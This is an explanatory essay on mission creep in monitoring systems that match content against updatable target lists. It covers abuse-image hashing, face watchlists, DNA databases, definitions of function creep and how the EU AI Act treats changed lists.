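# Mission creep through updatable target lists in AI monitoring systems

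## How monitoring systems that work from a list operate

Many monitoring systems search only for items on a list. A photo-sharing service compares each upload with fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images, a browser compares each web address with a list of fraudulent sites, and a police camera compares each passing face with photographs of wanted people. This target list is stored in a file separate from the software, so somebody can change it after the system has gone into service without rewriting the software or retraining a model.

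Most changes to these lists are routine. Operators add new abuse images, which appear every day, and remove people whom police have arrested. But because the lists are easy to edit, a system that the public or a regulator accepted for one purpose can come to serve another. This is called mission creep, or function creep, when the change escapes the scrutiny that the original purpose received. It often happens in small steps.

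### Who does what

The curator decides what goes on the target list. The best-known curators for child sexual abuse images are the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) explains that they are legally protected when they keep material that would be illegal for almost anyone else to possess.

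The operator acts on matches and runs the matching engine, the software or model that compares observations with the target list. The curator and the operator are often separate bodies. The IWF describes its role as compiling and supplying a list of web addresses, and lets each internet company choose how to block them. Police forces that use face recognition generally do both jobs, choosing the names and responding to the alerts.

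A changed list may reach the running system through a secure download, a phone's ordinary software update or a physical storage device. Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026), for example, provides for an encrypted USB stick to carry the list of wanted people to cameras at British ports.

Systems can respond to a match in very different ways. *The Law and Policy of Client-Side Scanning*, by Paul Rosenzweig in Lawfare, describes several possibilities for a messaging app. The software might just refuse to send the picture, or it might also tell the company that runs the app, or notify the police directly. A parent or guardian could receive the alert instead.

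The last role is the auditor, who independently checks the system's verdicts. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a design by Google engineers in which some auditors could see the list and the evidence behind each entry. A judge or journalist would see only the record of one user's exchange with the system, which the user would hand over to contest a decision. Existing arrangements are simpler. According to the IWF's *URL List Policy and Blocking Good Practice*, independent experts periodically inspect how the charity compiles its list, and anyone who believes that it blocks legal content may appeal.

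### Exact and approximate fingerprints

Image-scanning systems usually compare hashes, short fingerprints that a program computes from each file, rather than the pictures themselves. Hashes are quicker to compare than pictures, and the operator can recognise illegal images without storing them.

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, matches only exact copies. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single pixel produces a different one, as IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* points out. False matches are therefore extremely rare, but evasion is easy. Adding a caption or saving a JPEG as a PNG creates a file whose hash is not on the list, and such changes often happen by accident as pictures pass between services.

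A perceptual hash tolerates such changes because the program computes it from how the picture looks rather than from the bytes of the file, so similar pictures get similar hashes. The best-known such function is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with Dartmouth College. Facebook published the code for its own function, PDQ, in 2019, so outsiders can describe how it works in some detail.

### One photograph, step by step

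Suppose a service scans uploads with PDQ, a hashing algorithm. The operator has given PDQ to the curator, who has run it over a collection of known images and returned a list of hashes, L. A user uploads a photograph, x.

1. The matching engine computes the hash H(x). It reduces the photograph to a 16 × 16 grid of numbers describing its coarse patterns of light and dark, then writes 1 for each number above the median and 0 for the rest. The result is 256 bits long.
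2. The engine compares H(x) with each listed hash h and counts the positions at which the two differ. This count is the Hamming distance, d(H(x), h).
3. If the smallest of these distances is no greater than a threshold t, the engine flags the photograph.
4. A human reviewer may look at the flagged photograph and decide whether the match is real.
5. The operator removes a confirmed match, reports it to the authorities, or both, depending on the material and the local law. American providers must report child sexual abuse material to the national clearinghouse.

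When two hashes are neither identical nor very different, the threshold t determines whether they count as a match. The hashes of two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 of the 256 positions, and PDQ's developers reported that a distance of 30 or less was a good sign of a match. If the bits behaved like independent coin tosses, the standard deviation would be 8, and 30 would be about twelve standard deviations below the average. Hashes of real photographs can be closer than that model predicts. *MONET* (2026), which describes an image dataset whose duplicates were removed using an older 64-bit perceptual hash, reports unrelated pictures only one bit apart, including small objects against plain backgrounds, such as a bee, a bird and a coffee mug.

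Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested the threshold of 30 on 225,887 abuse images from Australian police investigations. Of the copies converted to another format, 99.96% still matched. A large opaque watermark prevented a match slightly more than half the time, and cropping away less than 5% of the picture was enough to push it past the threshold. A higher threshold would catch some of these copies but also flag more innocent pictures.

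The length of the list matters too, because each upload could falsely match any entry. IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists* gives a total of 3,224,085 hashes. With a perceptual hash that produced one false match in every 100 million comparisons, a list of that size would flag roughly 3% of innocent uploads, if the errors were independent. In the benchmark *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), two 64-bit codes had no usable threshold at even one in 100 million, because the maximum distance allowed for a match would have had to be less than zero. Adding entries can therefore increase false matches even if the matching software stays the same, and human reviewers have to handle the extra ones.

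### Addresses, faces and written policies

A blocklist holds identifiers of things to stop, such as telephone numbers, web pages, malicious files and the internet addresses of spammers. For web pages, the comparison is usually exact. Google's *Real Time Mode* documentation for Safe Browsing, the service behind browser warnings about dangerous sites, describes software that breaks an address into several expressions, computes a SHA-256 hash of each and returns one of three verdicts: safe, unsafe or unsure. An unsafe verdict might lead to a warning page or send a message to the spam folder. The operator also chooses how finely to apply the list. IWF entries mostly identify single pages, so a company that uses them to block whole domains will also block lawful material.

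Face watchlist software turns each listed photograph into a template, a set of numbers describing the features of the face, and does the same for every face that passes the camera. It compares each passing face with those on the list and raises an alert when a similarity score exceeds a threshold. Biometric Update reported in 2024 that London's Metropolitan Police used a threshold of 0.64. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a Home Office guide, summarises tests in which the system found 89% of listed people who walked past. At worst, it wrongly flagged one passer-by in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 images, which would mean ten people in a crowd of 60,000. Officers compare the two pictures before they approach anyone. The High Court (2026) noted in a judgment on the technology that the system immediately deletes the biometric data of people who do not match.

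Text is harder to scan. According to Abelson and colleagues, Europol scans for about 5,000 keywords related to drugs and guns, including slang, and they expect that using the same method on everyone's phone would flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists. A policy prompt replaces the keywords with written instructions to a language model, such as "flag any message that offers a firearm for sale". The model reads the instructions together with each message and returns a verdict. Editing the instructions changes what the system looks for without changing the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training.

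### The same engine with another list

A simplified example of hash matching shows how little has to change for a system to look for something else. Each hash has eight bits, and the distance threshold is t = 1. The first target list holds the hashes of three abuse images: 10110011, 11000101 and 00001111. Three users upload pictures, and the engine computes the distance from each picture's hash to the three entries in turn.

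| Upload | Hash | Distances to first list | Distances to second list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resized copy of an abuse image | 10110010 | **1**, 6, 6 | 7, 3, 3 |
| Photograph of a protest leaflet | 01101100 | 7, 4, 4 | **1**, 5, 5 |
| Picture of a cat | 00110100 | 4, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 4 |

With the first list in place, the engine flags only the abuse image. The curator then replaces the three entries with 01101101, 10011000 and 11010110, the hashes of three protest leaflets. The engine now flags the leaflet and lets the abuse image pass. The hashing function, threshold and code are unchanged, and an engineer who inspected the update would see only that three strings of digits had replaced three others. If the system has a review step, a human reviewer would see the leaflet and notice the change, but that would help only if the reviewer answers to somebody who objects.

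Immigration Enforcement does something similar under a published policy. At ports, it borrows cameras and staff from a police force that already uses face recognition. It then loads its own watchlist, which covers people returning in breach of deportation orders and people wanted on warrant for immigration offences.

A system that relies on a trained classifier is harder to retarget this way, because the curator's material goes into training the model, so a new target generally requires new weights.

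### On a server or on the user's device

Most scanning happens on the operator's servers, after content arrives there. The operator can keep both the list and the algorithm in-house, has plenty of computing power, and can look for patterns across many accounts.

End-to-end encryption prevents scanning on the server because only the sender and the intended recipients hold the keys to decrypt the content. Client-side scanning moves the check to the user's own phone or computer, usually before the app encrypts or uploads the content. Apple's design of August 2021 was the first concrete proposal. The steps are much the same as on a server, but the list, or some protected form of it, reaches every device through normal software updates, and a match probably triggers a second automated check on the server before any human review.

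Whether checking messages against a list on the user's device respects encryption depends largely on what happens after a match. Kamara, Knodel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Outside Looking In* that the privacy guarantee may remain intact if the warning stays on the device, but that reporting a match to the server reveals something about a private message to a third party. They also object that a determined user can extract a list stored on millions of phones or test content against it. Cheap phones may have trouble running the check at all.

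Google (2024) adopted a mix of the two arrangements for Safe Browsing. Chrome used to check web addresses against a list stored on the device. It now sends an encrypted fragment of each address's hash to be checked against a list on Google's server, through a relay run by another company. The relay can see the user's network address but not the fragments, and it passes the fragments to Google without the address.

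### Why lists change, and why many are secret

Google moved the list off the device because its browsers refreshed their copies only every 30 to 60 minutes, while most unsafe sites existed for less than ten. Some lists are much slower than others. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) compared other phishing lists with that of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, and found that one lagged behind it by a median of 64 days and another by a median of 931 days.

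Lists of abuse material also change quickly. IWF's *All-time hash data* reports 317,101 newly identified images and videos in 2025. Its list of web addresses, which changes twice a day, held 260,699 different addresses over the year but only 6,923 on an average day, so a typical entry stayed on it for about ten days. Removing entries matters as much as adding them. Analysts remove pages that no longer carry the material, and curators have to correct mistakes, such as the family bath-time photographs that Rosenzweig says have ended up in hash databases. A face watchlist becomes outdated when a court withdraws a warrant or an officer makes an arrest. Computer Weekly reports that the Metropolitan Police draw up each list less than 24 hours before a deployment and delete it straight afterwards. A law that froze any of these lists on the day of approval would make the system worse at its approved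 job.

There are also reasonable arguments for keeping lists secret. A published list of abuse pages would help people who want such pages find them, so the IWF binds its licensees to confidentiality. A fraudster who could freely query a phishing list would learn which of their pages were still safe to use, and someone trading illegal images could alter each one until it stopped matching. Signal, the encrypted messaging app, publishes nearly all its code but withholds its spam filter because, its developers wrote, "spammers would just read it and adjust their tactics". Publishing a watchlist would also identify the people on it, who may include suspects whom no court has convicted, or missing and vulnerable people who have done nothing wrong.

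The law also makes lists of abuse images hard to check, because an outsider who obtained the hashes could not lawfully collect the pictures to compare with them. Thomas and colleagues, whose design aims at transparency, know of no way to stop a curator from adding harmless content to a list. They assume that curators might cheat if they expected to get away with it.

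## What counts as mission creep

Lists have to change for these systems to work, so a useful definition of mission creep must separate routine changes from those that should be debated. The phrase first appeared in American newspapers in 1993, in coverage of an intervention in Somalia that began as humanitarian relief and turned into a search for a warlord. Writers on surveillance more often say "function creep". *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), a paper on airline passenger screening, uses that term in its usual sense, for surveillance methods that spread gradually and imperceptibly into new domains or purposes.

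### Koops's definition

Hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep" to criticise a technology, but the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops could find none that analysed the concept. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system.

A system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do, which is narrower than what it can do. The teaching note *function creep* gives the example of a hammer, which is for hitting nails but could also be used as a weapon. A matching engine can look for any picture that has a hash, but its proper activity may be to find abuse images.

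A target list's proper activity may be defined in a statute, the curator's criteria, the contract between curator and operator, or what the operator told its users. These sources may disagree or be too vague to help. British law once allowed police to use stored DNA for purposes including any "related to the prevention or detection of crime". In *Nothing to hide, nothing to fear?* (2009), the Human Genetics Commission, a government advisory body, warned that rules tying data to its original purpose are hard to apply when that purpose is so broad. Almost any new police use would fall within it, so on paper hardly any would count as mission creep.

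In Koops's phrase, "imperceptibly" qualifies "transformative", so the change need not be secret, and people may see it but miss its significance. Koops argues that creep differs from innovation because it involves a change in quality that people do not sufficiently acknowledge as transformative and therefore do not discuss. A curator could announce every addition to a system's list and its mission could still creep, if nobody noticed that the additions together had produced a different system.

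Calling a change "contestable" leaves open whether it is bad. Koops calls the label pejorative and lists stealth and uncanniness among the associations of "creep", but he says people use it in arguments mainly to demand a debate that has not happened. That debate might end in approval, since newness alone is not a good enough reason to object to a change. The Human Genetics Commission thought function creep was often beneficial, and it described how Britain had relaxed the law so that the police DNA database could help to identify victims of terrorist attacks and of the 2004 Asian tsunami.

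### Whether creep is an exception, and who causes it

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz argues that creep is the "modus operandi" of face recognition and similar systems, because developers build them to be repurposed. Calling each new use an exception suggests that somebody had the system under control, and it draws attention away from who chose the original purpose and whom that purpose protected.

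Kornweitz's argument fits target lists well, since engineers design them to be edited. But if every system with such a list is always undergoing mission creep, the term no longer distinguishes a curator who adds this week's abuse images from one who adds protest leaflets. The argument is more useful as a reason to ask where a stated purpose came from than as a new definition of mission creep.

Koops's main example is a partnership that the United Nations World Food Programme, which keeps a biometric database of food aid recipients, announced with Palantir, an American data analytics and defence company. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and punish them. The Programme said that Palantir had no access to the personal data. By Koops's definition this was not creep, because the system's activity stayed the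 same. The workers were still afraid, and a scanning system could cause a similar harm if people stopped sending lawful pictures because they suspected that somebody might one day add those pictures to the target list. It seems clearer to call this a harm from the possibility of creep.

Writers also disagree about what causes creep. Some treat surveillance technology as if it spread through society by its own momentum. *It all happened so slowly* (Dahl and Sætnan, 2009), a study of forensic DNA databases that focuses on Norway's, looks instead at how people use the technology. It attributes creep to inventive users, tools that can be interpreted in more than one way, and moral standards that shift once a system is in place. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) adds that somebody has to bring the laws, tools and targets together in a new arrangement, which may be hard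 work.

The evidence comes from Denmark, which set up a police DNA database in 2000 for a limited set of serious crimes such as homicide, sexual assault and arson. Police could not register burglars, but they could store unidentified DNA from any crime scene. A new laboratory technique could extract a profile from the saliva on a cigarette butt. Police on the island of Bornholm, facing a wave of burglaries, began to collect cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles and asked the national police to store the profiles. When they charged somebody with burglary, they compared that person's DNA with the stored traces but did not register it, because registering it would have been illegal.

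An early match led to 44 counts of burglary and theft, and most other districts copied the method. By 2004 the database held far more unidentified profiles from burglaries than all other profiles combined. Parliament voted in 2005 to let police register burglars as well.

The new technique was necessary, but a local police force decided how to use it and found the gap in the rules. Creep can also stall, as it did after European governments planned to connect their DNA databases by August 2011. Five years later the network was only partly working, largely because several countries had built incompatible software. All of this is consistent with Koops, who is concerned with which changes need a debate, while Bøge and Lauritsen are concerned with how people bring them about.

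### Five kinds of change

Critics often use "expansion" to mean several different things. Suppose a messaging app checks the pictures users send to strangers against a list of known abuse images and blocks any matches.

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| More entries of the same kind | The curator adds abuse images that analysts found this week. |
| Category expansion | The curator adds pictures of terrorist violence to the list. |
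| Second list | The operator also loads a photo agency's list of pirated pictures. |
| Change of use | The app starts to report matches to the police. |
| Scanning more people or data | The app checks every picture stored on the phone. |

Adding entries of the same kind to a target list is ordinary maintenance. A longer list may produce more false matches, but the system is still doing what people accepted.

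Category expansion occurs when the same curator adds a new kind of target. When the British DNA database began in 1995, police could generally keep a person's profile only if that person was convicted. From 2003 they could permanently keep the profile of anyone they arrested for a recordable offence, which includes begging and drunkenness. The Human Genetics Commission described this as a move from a database of offenders to a database of suspects.

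Mission creep can occur when someone adds a second list to a system, even if the curator of the first list has changed nothing. An auditor could inspect the abuse-image list every week, find nothing wrong and never learn that the same engine was also scanning for pirated photographs. In one published example, Immigration Enforcement used borrowed police cameras with its own watchlist.

The engine may also be able to do more than its builders intended. In *Emergent AI Surveillance*, Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (2025) trained models to search video for a particular object, such as one car, using data that contained no people. The models could still pick out individual people, with a mean average precision (a measure of how well a search ranks the correct results) of up to 87.2%. Keeping people out of the searchable index and altering the training brought accuracy below 2%, but searching with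 a cropped picture of a person or their clothing partly restored the ability. Without such safeguards, police could switch from looking for cars to looking for people by supplying a different picture.

A change of use keeps the same entries on the list but changes what happens after a match, or who can search the list. Danish police collected DNA profiles for their own investigations, and by 2004 they were routinely exchanging them with other European forces. As a result, a person whose profile Denmark already held could become a suspect in another country.

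A system can also scan more people or data without any change to its list. In familial searching, police look for partial matches between DNA from a crime scene and the profiles on file, which may point to relatives of the people listed. The search can therefore reach people who were never on the list. A change in the law can also widen a system's reach by making a voluntary scheme compulsory. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese system that ties AI agents to verified owners, and calls a voluntary credential and compulsory registration "categorically different objects". It calls for a new assessment if registration becomes mandatory, even though the technology would be the same.

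### Mistakes and secret abuse

Some bad entries are not mission creep, since the list's existing purpose is enough to explain what is wrong with them. A family's bath-time photograph that ends up in a database of abuse images never met the curator's criteria, and a competent curator who learned of the mistake would remove it. A police officer who adds a former partner's number plate to a watchlist is abusing the system, and hides the entry because the rules forbid it.

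The people responsible for mission creep would usually defend the change if asked. The rules may permit it, or the people who wrote them may never have considered it. An appeals process can correct a mistake, and access logs can expose an abusive officer, but neither will do much about a change that both the curator and the operator consider proper. Addressing such a change requires someone to reconsider what the system is for.

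A breach of the rules can become policy. British police inspectors reported in 2000 that forces might have kept as many as 50,000 DNA profiles that the law required them to destroy. Parliament amended the law the following year to allow police to keep such profiles, and the Human Genetics Commission says that the unlawful retention was part of the reason. After the amendment, critics could no longer just ask the police to obey the law and had to argue that the law itself was wrong.

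### Hard cases

**AI-generated abuse images.** A curator whose list contains photographs of child sexual abuse might start adding realistic AI-generated images of such abuse. If the list's purpose is to find illegal sexual images of children, and the law bans both kinds, the new entries belong to the same category, and leaving them out would make the system less effective. But if the operator and the public accepted the list because every entry recorded the abuse of a real child, wholly synthetic images are a new category.

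An altered photograph of a real child falls somewhere between an original photograph and a synthetic picture. After synthetic pictures, the list could expand to drawings and then to written stories. Each addition would be a short step from the one before but a long way from the original photographs, which is the sort of transformation that Koops thinks people fail to notice. Adding realistic synthetic pictures is probably not creep where the law treats them like photographs. The curator could still label them separately, so that operators could decide whether to accept them and outsiders could see where the next step began.

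An expansion that a legislature openly approves is sometimes called mission creep, although a definition based on escaping scrutiny would seem to exclude it. Canada changed its law in 2008 so that more than 350 offences qualified for its DNA data bank. Cape Breton Spectator's *Back to the DNA Bank* (2023) calls this mission creep and notes that the federal privacy commissioner's office raised the alarm in 2009. On Koops's reading, whether such an expansion counts depends on whether the legislators recognised that they were changing the system's purpose.

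Britain's Parliament may never have had a proper chance to decide whether there should be a national DNA database. It built the legal basis for one by amending a 1984 statute on police powers, passed before anyone used DNA in forensic work. Amendments in 1994, 1997, 2001 and 2003 widened the grounds for taking or keeping samples. Parliament approved each one, but according to the Human Genetics Commission it never debated establishing the database. The Danish parliament did vote on whether police should use the Danish database against burglars, but by the time it considered the question, police had been doing so for more than four years.

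A statute also doesn't guarantee that an expansion respects people's rights. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of two people who had been suspected but never convicted, and who wanted their records removed from the British database. The judges criticised the "blanket and indiscriminate" power to keep such records, although Parliament had granted it. The expansion turned out to be reversible. Skinner and Wienroth's *Was this an ending?* reports that about 7,753,000 DNA samples were destroyed, which a minister described to Parliament in December 2012 as a step towards implementing a new law, the Protection of Freedoms Act.

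Authorisation therefore shows that someone with the power to make a change made it, but not that anyone considered the change as a whole. If a legislature debates a new purpose and votes for it, the expansion is authorised, and opponents can attack it on its merits. A series of amendments can be lawful and still be creep in Koops's sense if the system as a whole is never debated.

A list may be widened to correct a bias, which is partly why the technology industry's shared database of terrorist material grew. Whether such a change is mission creep depends on where the bias lies. If the criteria covered every violent group but staff had looked mainly for one, adding the others brings the list closer to its stated purpose. If the criteria named only one kind of group, adding others requires new criteria and is a category expansion, even if the motive is good.

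The problem was more extreme in the British DNA database, which held the profiles of more than three quarters of black men aged 18 to 35. One proposed remedy was to include everybody. Liberty, a civil liberties organisation, warned that unequal coverage could become an argument for keeping more people's DNA. The Human Genetics Commission concluded that avoiding discrimination was not a sufficient reason to register the whole population. It used the term "function leap" for the replacement of a database's original purpose with a new one, and gave the hypothetical example of a police investigation database becoming a general biometric database. Removing people who should not be on a list can also make it fairer, and is not mission creep.

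A target list can stay the same while the penalty for being on it changes. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) takes function creep to mean outward growth, and argues that the concept therefore misses systems that keep the same role but become more punitive. The paper looks instead at who bears the burden of a false positive, the state or the person flagged. Michigan's MiDAS system, built to detect unemployment benefit fraud, falsely accused tens of thousands of people. Officials activated it with a single administrative decision, but reversing that decision took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

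MiDAS shows how much can depend on the consequences of an error, and this also applies to systems that match against a list. If the messaging app only blocks pictures, a false match stops the user from sending one photograph. If it reports every match to the police, the same error may lead to an arrest. Dedyaev would describe the change from blocking to reporting as a shift from support towards control, not as creep. Koops's definition can include it, because it covers changes in a system's proper activity even if the system doesn't grow. An auditor who compared only the old and new lists would miss the change, because the lists would be identical.

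## How governing a list differs from governing a model

A regulator who approves a model can expect it to behave much the same way next month, because its weights stay fixed until someone retrains it. Approving a target list gives less assurance, since the curator may have replaced much of it by then. The European Union's rules for AI grew out of product safety law, in which a manufacturer assesses a finished product before selling it, and that approach suits models better than lists.

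| | Target list | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The curator, sometimes a single analyst or officer | Engineers with training data and computing power |
| Cost and speed | Very cheap; minutes to a day | Usually dearer; hours to months |
| Testing beforehand | A check that each entry meets the criteria | Tests of the whole model's performance |
| Record of versions | Varies; some curators delete old lists | Usually numbered releases |
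| Access for outsiders | Often none | Often a chance to test it, without seeing the weights |
| Challenge by an affected person | The curator can delete the entry | Engineers may have to retrain the model |

Updating a list takes less work than changing a model, but the difference is smaller than it used to be, since an engineer can adapt a small classifier in an afternoon. Some changes are also hard to class as either a list update or a model change. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a recruitment system whose user lowers the score that a candidate needs to reach the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but the system's risks may change. The match threshold of a face recognition system is a similar setting.

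Developers usually test a new model as a whole. They may enter it on a public comparison site, show its answers to a random sample of users, or give selected customers a preview. A curator's analyst usually checks only whether a new entry belongs on the list. That check doesn't measure how many harmless images the entry matches, although an operator could find out by running the entry against a large sample of them.

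The public can also learn how well a model works while the list stays secret. The Home Office could publish accuracy figures for police face recognition software without naming anyone on a watchlist, and a researcher can test a model on their own photographs. London's police delete each watchlist after use, so an outsider would also struggle to find out later who was on it.

### Correcting a single mistake

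The main advantage of a list is that its entries are separate. If a family's bath-time photograph has ended up in a database of abuse images, the curator can delete its hash without affecting the other entries, and the false matches will stop when operators receive the next update.

A classifier trained on the same photograph has no entry to delete, because training spreads what the model learns across many weights, each of which also affects how it classifies other pictures. Engineers can retrain it without the photograph or try "unlearning", adjusting the weights to reduce the influence of particular examples. Either method may change how the model classifies other pictures, so they have to test it again. Schnurr includes unlearning among the changes that could affect a system's compliance with EU law, so correcting a model's mistake might lead to a new assessment.

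Lists are better suited to appeals than models are, because a court can order one person's removal from a watchlist and an inspector can confirm that it happened. But the person has to know about the entry before they can appeal, and deleting it from the curator's copy does not remove it from other operators' copies or retract reports those operators have already sent to the police.

### When a new list counts as a new system

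The EU's AI Act of 2024 is probably the most important law for deciding whether a changed list requires fresh scrutiny. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The provider of such a system, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment before release to show that the system meets requirements in areas such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. The Act calls the organisation that uses the system the deployer.

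Many list-based systems never reach this stage. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the Act's definitions, describes an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate an output. A browser that checks web addresses against a blocklist probably does not qualify, and neither does a hash function with a fixed formula, such as PDQ, but a neural network that computes hashes might. Even if it does, scanning private messages for known abuse images is not among the high-risk uses in Annex III, so the provider has no conformity assessment to repeat when the list changes.

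Remote face recognition is on the list of high-risk uses. The Act defines it partly by the comparison of people's biometric data with a "reference database", which would include a police watchlist. A provider must assess such a system again after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change made after release is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it.
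2. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the "specific context and conditions of use". No court has yet applied these definitions to a watchlist, but their wording suggests the following answers.

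| Change to a face watchlist | New assessment? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Police add newly wanted people | No | The provider expected routine updates |
| The list grows from 10,000 faces to 500,000 | Perhaps | Extra false alerts may affect compliance on accuracy |
| Police add people with unpaid fines to a list of violent suspects | Depends | The stated purpose may or may not cover them |
| An immigration agency loads its own list | Depends | The agency may be using the system in a new context |
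| Alerts start going to a private security firm | Depends | The stated conditions of use may cover who receives them |

A longer list could produce many more false alerts. If errors were independent and police kept the same threshold, a list of 500,000 would raise the worst false alert rate in the British tests from one passer-by in 6,000 to about one in 120. A crowd of 60,000 would then produce around 500 false alerts. A provider that had assessed only the shorter list would find it hard to argue that nothing relevant had changed.

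For the last three rows, much depends on how the provider described the system's purpose. Adding people with unpaid fines changes the purpose of a system described as finding people wanted for violent offences, but almost any list fits a system described as locating "persons of interest to the user". Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment, because its scope determines which later changes need another one.

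A provider that writes a broad description has to consider the risks of every use it covers, and any later change still has to stay within the limits of that risk assessment. An outside body may also have to review a biometric system, although providers of most other high-risk systems in Annex III do their own assessments. That body could refuse a description that would permit any list.

One could also argue under the Act that loading a new list does not change the system. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a model's learnable parameters, and a watchlist isn't used that way. It defines input data as data the system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output, which describes a watchlist fairly well. On that reading, a police force that loads different faces is using the system without modifying it, though it would still have to follow the provider's instructions.

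In Schnurr's main example, by contrast, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then feeds it performance reviews and attendance records to evaluate existing staff for promotion. Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification if the system's first assessment did not anticipate it. But the retailer also adds video analysis and moves the system from one high-risk use to another. Schnurr finds the law less clear when a purpose expands within a single high-risk use. Most changes to a face watchlist are like this, because the activity remains remote biometric identification whether police are looking for murderers or for people who have missed a court date.

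Official guidance could settle some of this. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. Schnurr's paper, published by a think tank whose series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, recommends that the guidelines include examples of changes that do and do not count, as European guidance on medical devices already does. The paper groups technical changes into those affecting the model, the wider system and the safeguards. One of its examples is integrating an additional data source, which might cover adding a second list. It does not mention replacing the contents of a source the system already uses.

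### Who is responsible after the change

Anyone who repurposes an AI system can take on the legal duties of a provider. The European Commission's *Article 25*, the AI Act's rule on responsibility along the supply chain, gives these duties to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or who changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A shopping centre that bought software for counting visitors and adapted it to recognise banned shoplifters would probably become the provider of a high-risk system.

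The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Amendments made in 2026 specify that this help includes technical documents, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

These rules suit a buyer who adapts a product more than they suit a curator who sends out a list. The Act's definition of "operator" is wider than usual and includes providers, deployers, manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. A charity or agency that only chooses the list's entries is none of these. It might count as a third party that supplies a component, and would then need a written agreement with the provider about information and technical help. That agreement is meant to help the provider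 comply with the Act, but it need not restrict what the curator adds.

The rule also gives deployers a reason to play down a change. A police force that describes a new category as a modification may have to take on all the duties of a provider, but it takes on none of them if it calls the category a routine update.

### Which duties apply now

As of December 2026, hardly any of these rules apply yet. The definitions have applied since February 2025. The duties on high-risk systems, including Article 25, were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including remote face recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

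One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the new starting date, the duties apply only once somebody significantly changes its design. The provider can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but privately operated ones have no final deadline.

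Changing the entries on a watchlist is hard to describe as a change in the system's design, because the software was built to accept new entries. A shop that installs face recognition in 2027 could therefore replace its whole watchlist in 2029 without bringing the system under the high-risk rules. A police force could probably do the same until August 2030, although other laws would still limit what it could do.

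### A closed list of offences

The Act takes a different approach to live face recognition by police in public places. Article 5 has banned it since February 2025, except for certain purposes, so the law itself restricts whom a watchlist may contain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the exceptions:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
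- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in an offence that appears in Annex II and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

Annex II names 16 kinds of offence, including terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, drug trafficking and armed robbery, and broader ones such as environmental crime and sabotage. It does not include shoplifting or ordinary burglary, so police could not use live face recognition to find a suspected burglar, however accurate the software was.

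Outside terrorist threats, police may use the technology only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, which is much narrower than checking everyone who walks past against a list of thousands of wanted people. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, except in a genuine emergency, when police can start first but must request approval within 24 hours. National law must also permit the use, and a country may allow it for fewer purposes or offences than the Act does.

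A closed list of offences is harder to expand than a watchlist. The Commission alone can amend some parts of the Act, including the annex of high-risk uses, but not Annex II. Adding burglary would take a new law, passed by the European Parliament and by ministers from the member states, so any attempt would at least be public. Those institutions could still expand the list. They amended Article 5 in 2026, though to add bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

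The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, places closed to the public, or a shop looking for thieves on its own behalf. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that such uses generally come under the high-risk rules, which do not yet apply. The Act's limits on live use do not bind police in Britain, who work under different rules.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical devices that the manufacturer expects to update. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the agency to approve "predetermined change control plans". According to the FDA's guidance of December 2024, a plan for AI software should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without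 a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

A regulator could approve a list in a similar way. A plan for an abuse-image scanner might allow only images that are illegal under a named statute, cap the number of entries, and require testing every release against a sample of innocent photographs. The curator could then add thousands of new images a week without further approval. Adding terrorist videos would fall outside the plan, however well the system detected them.

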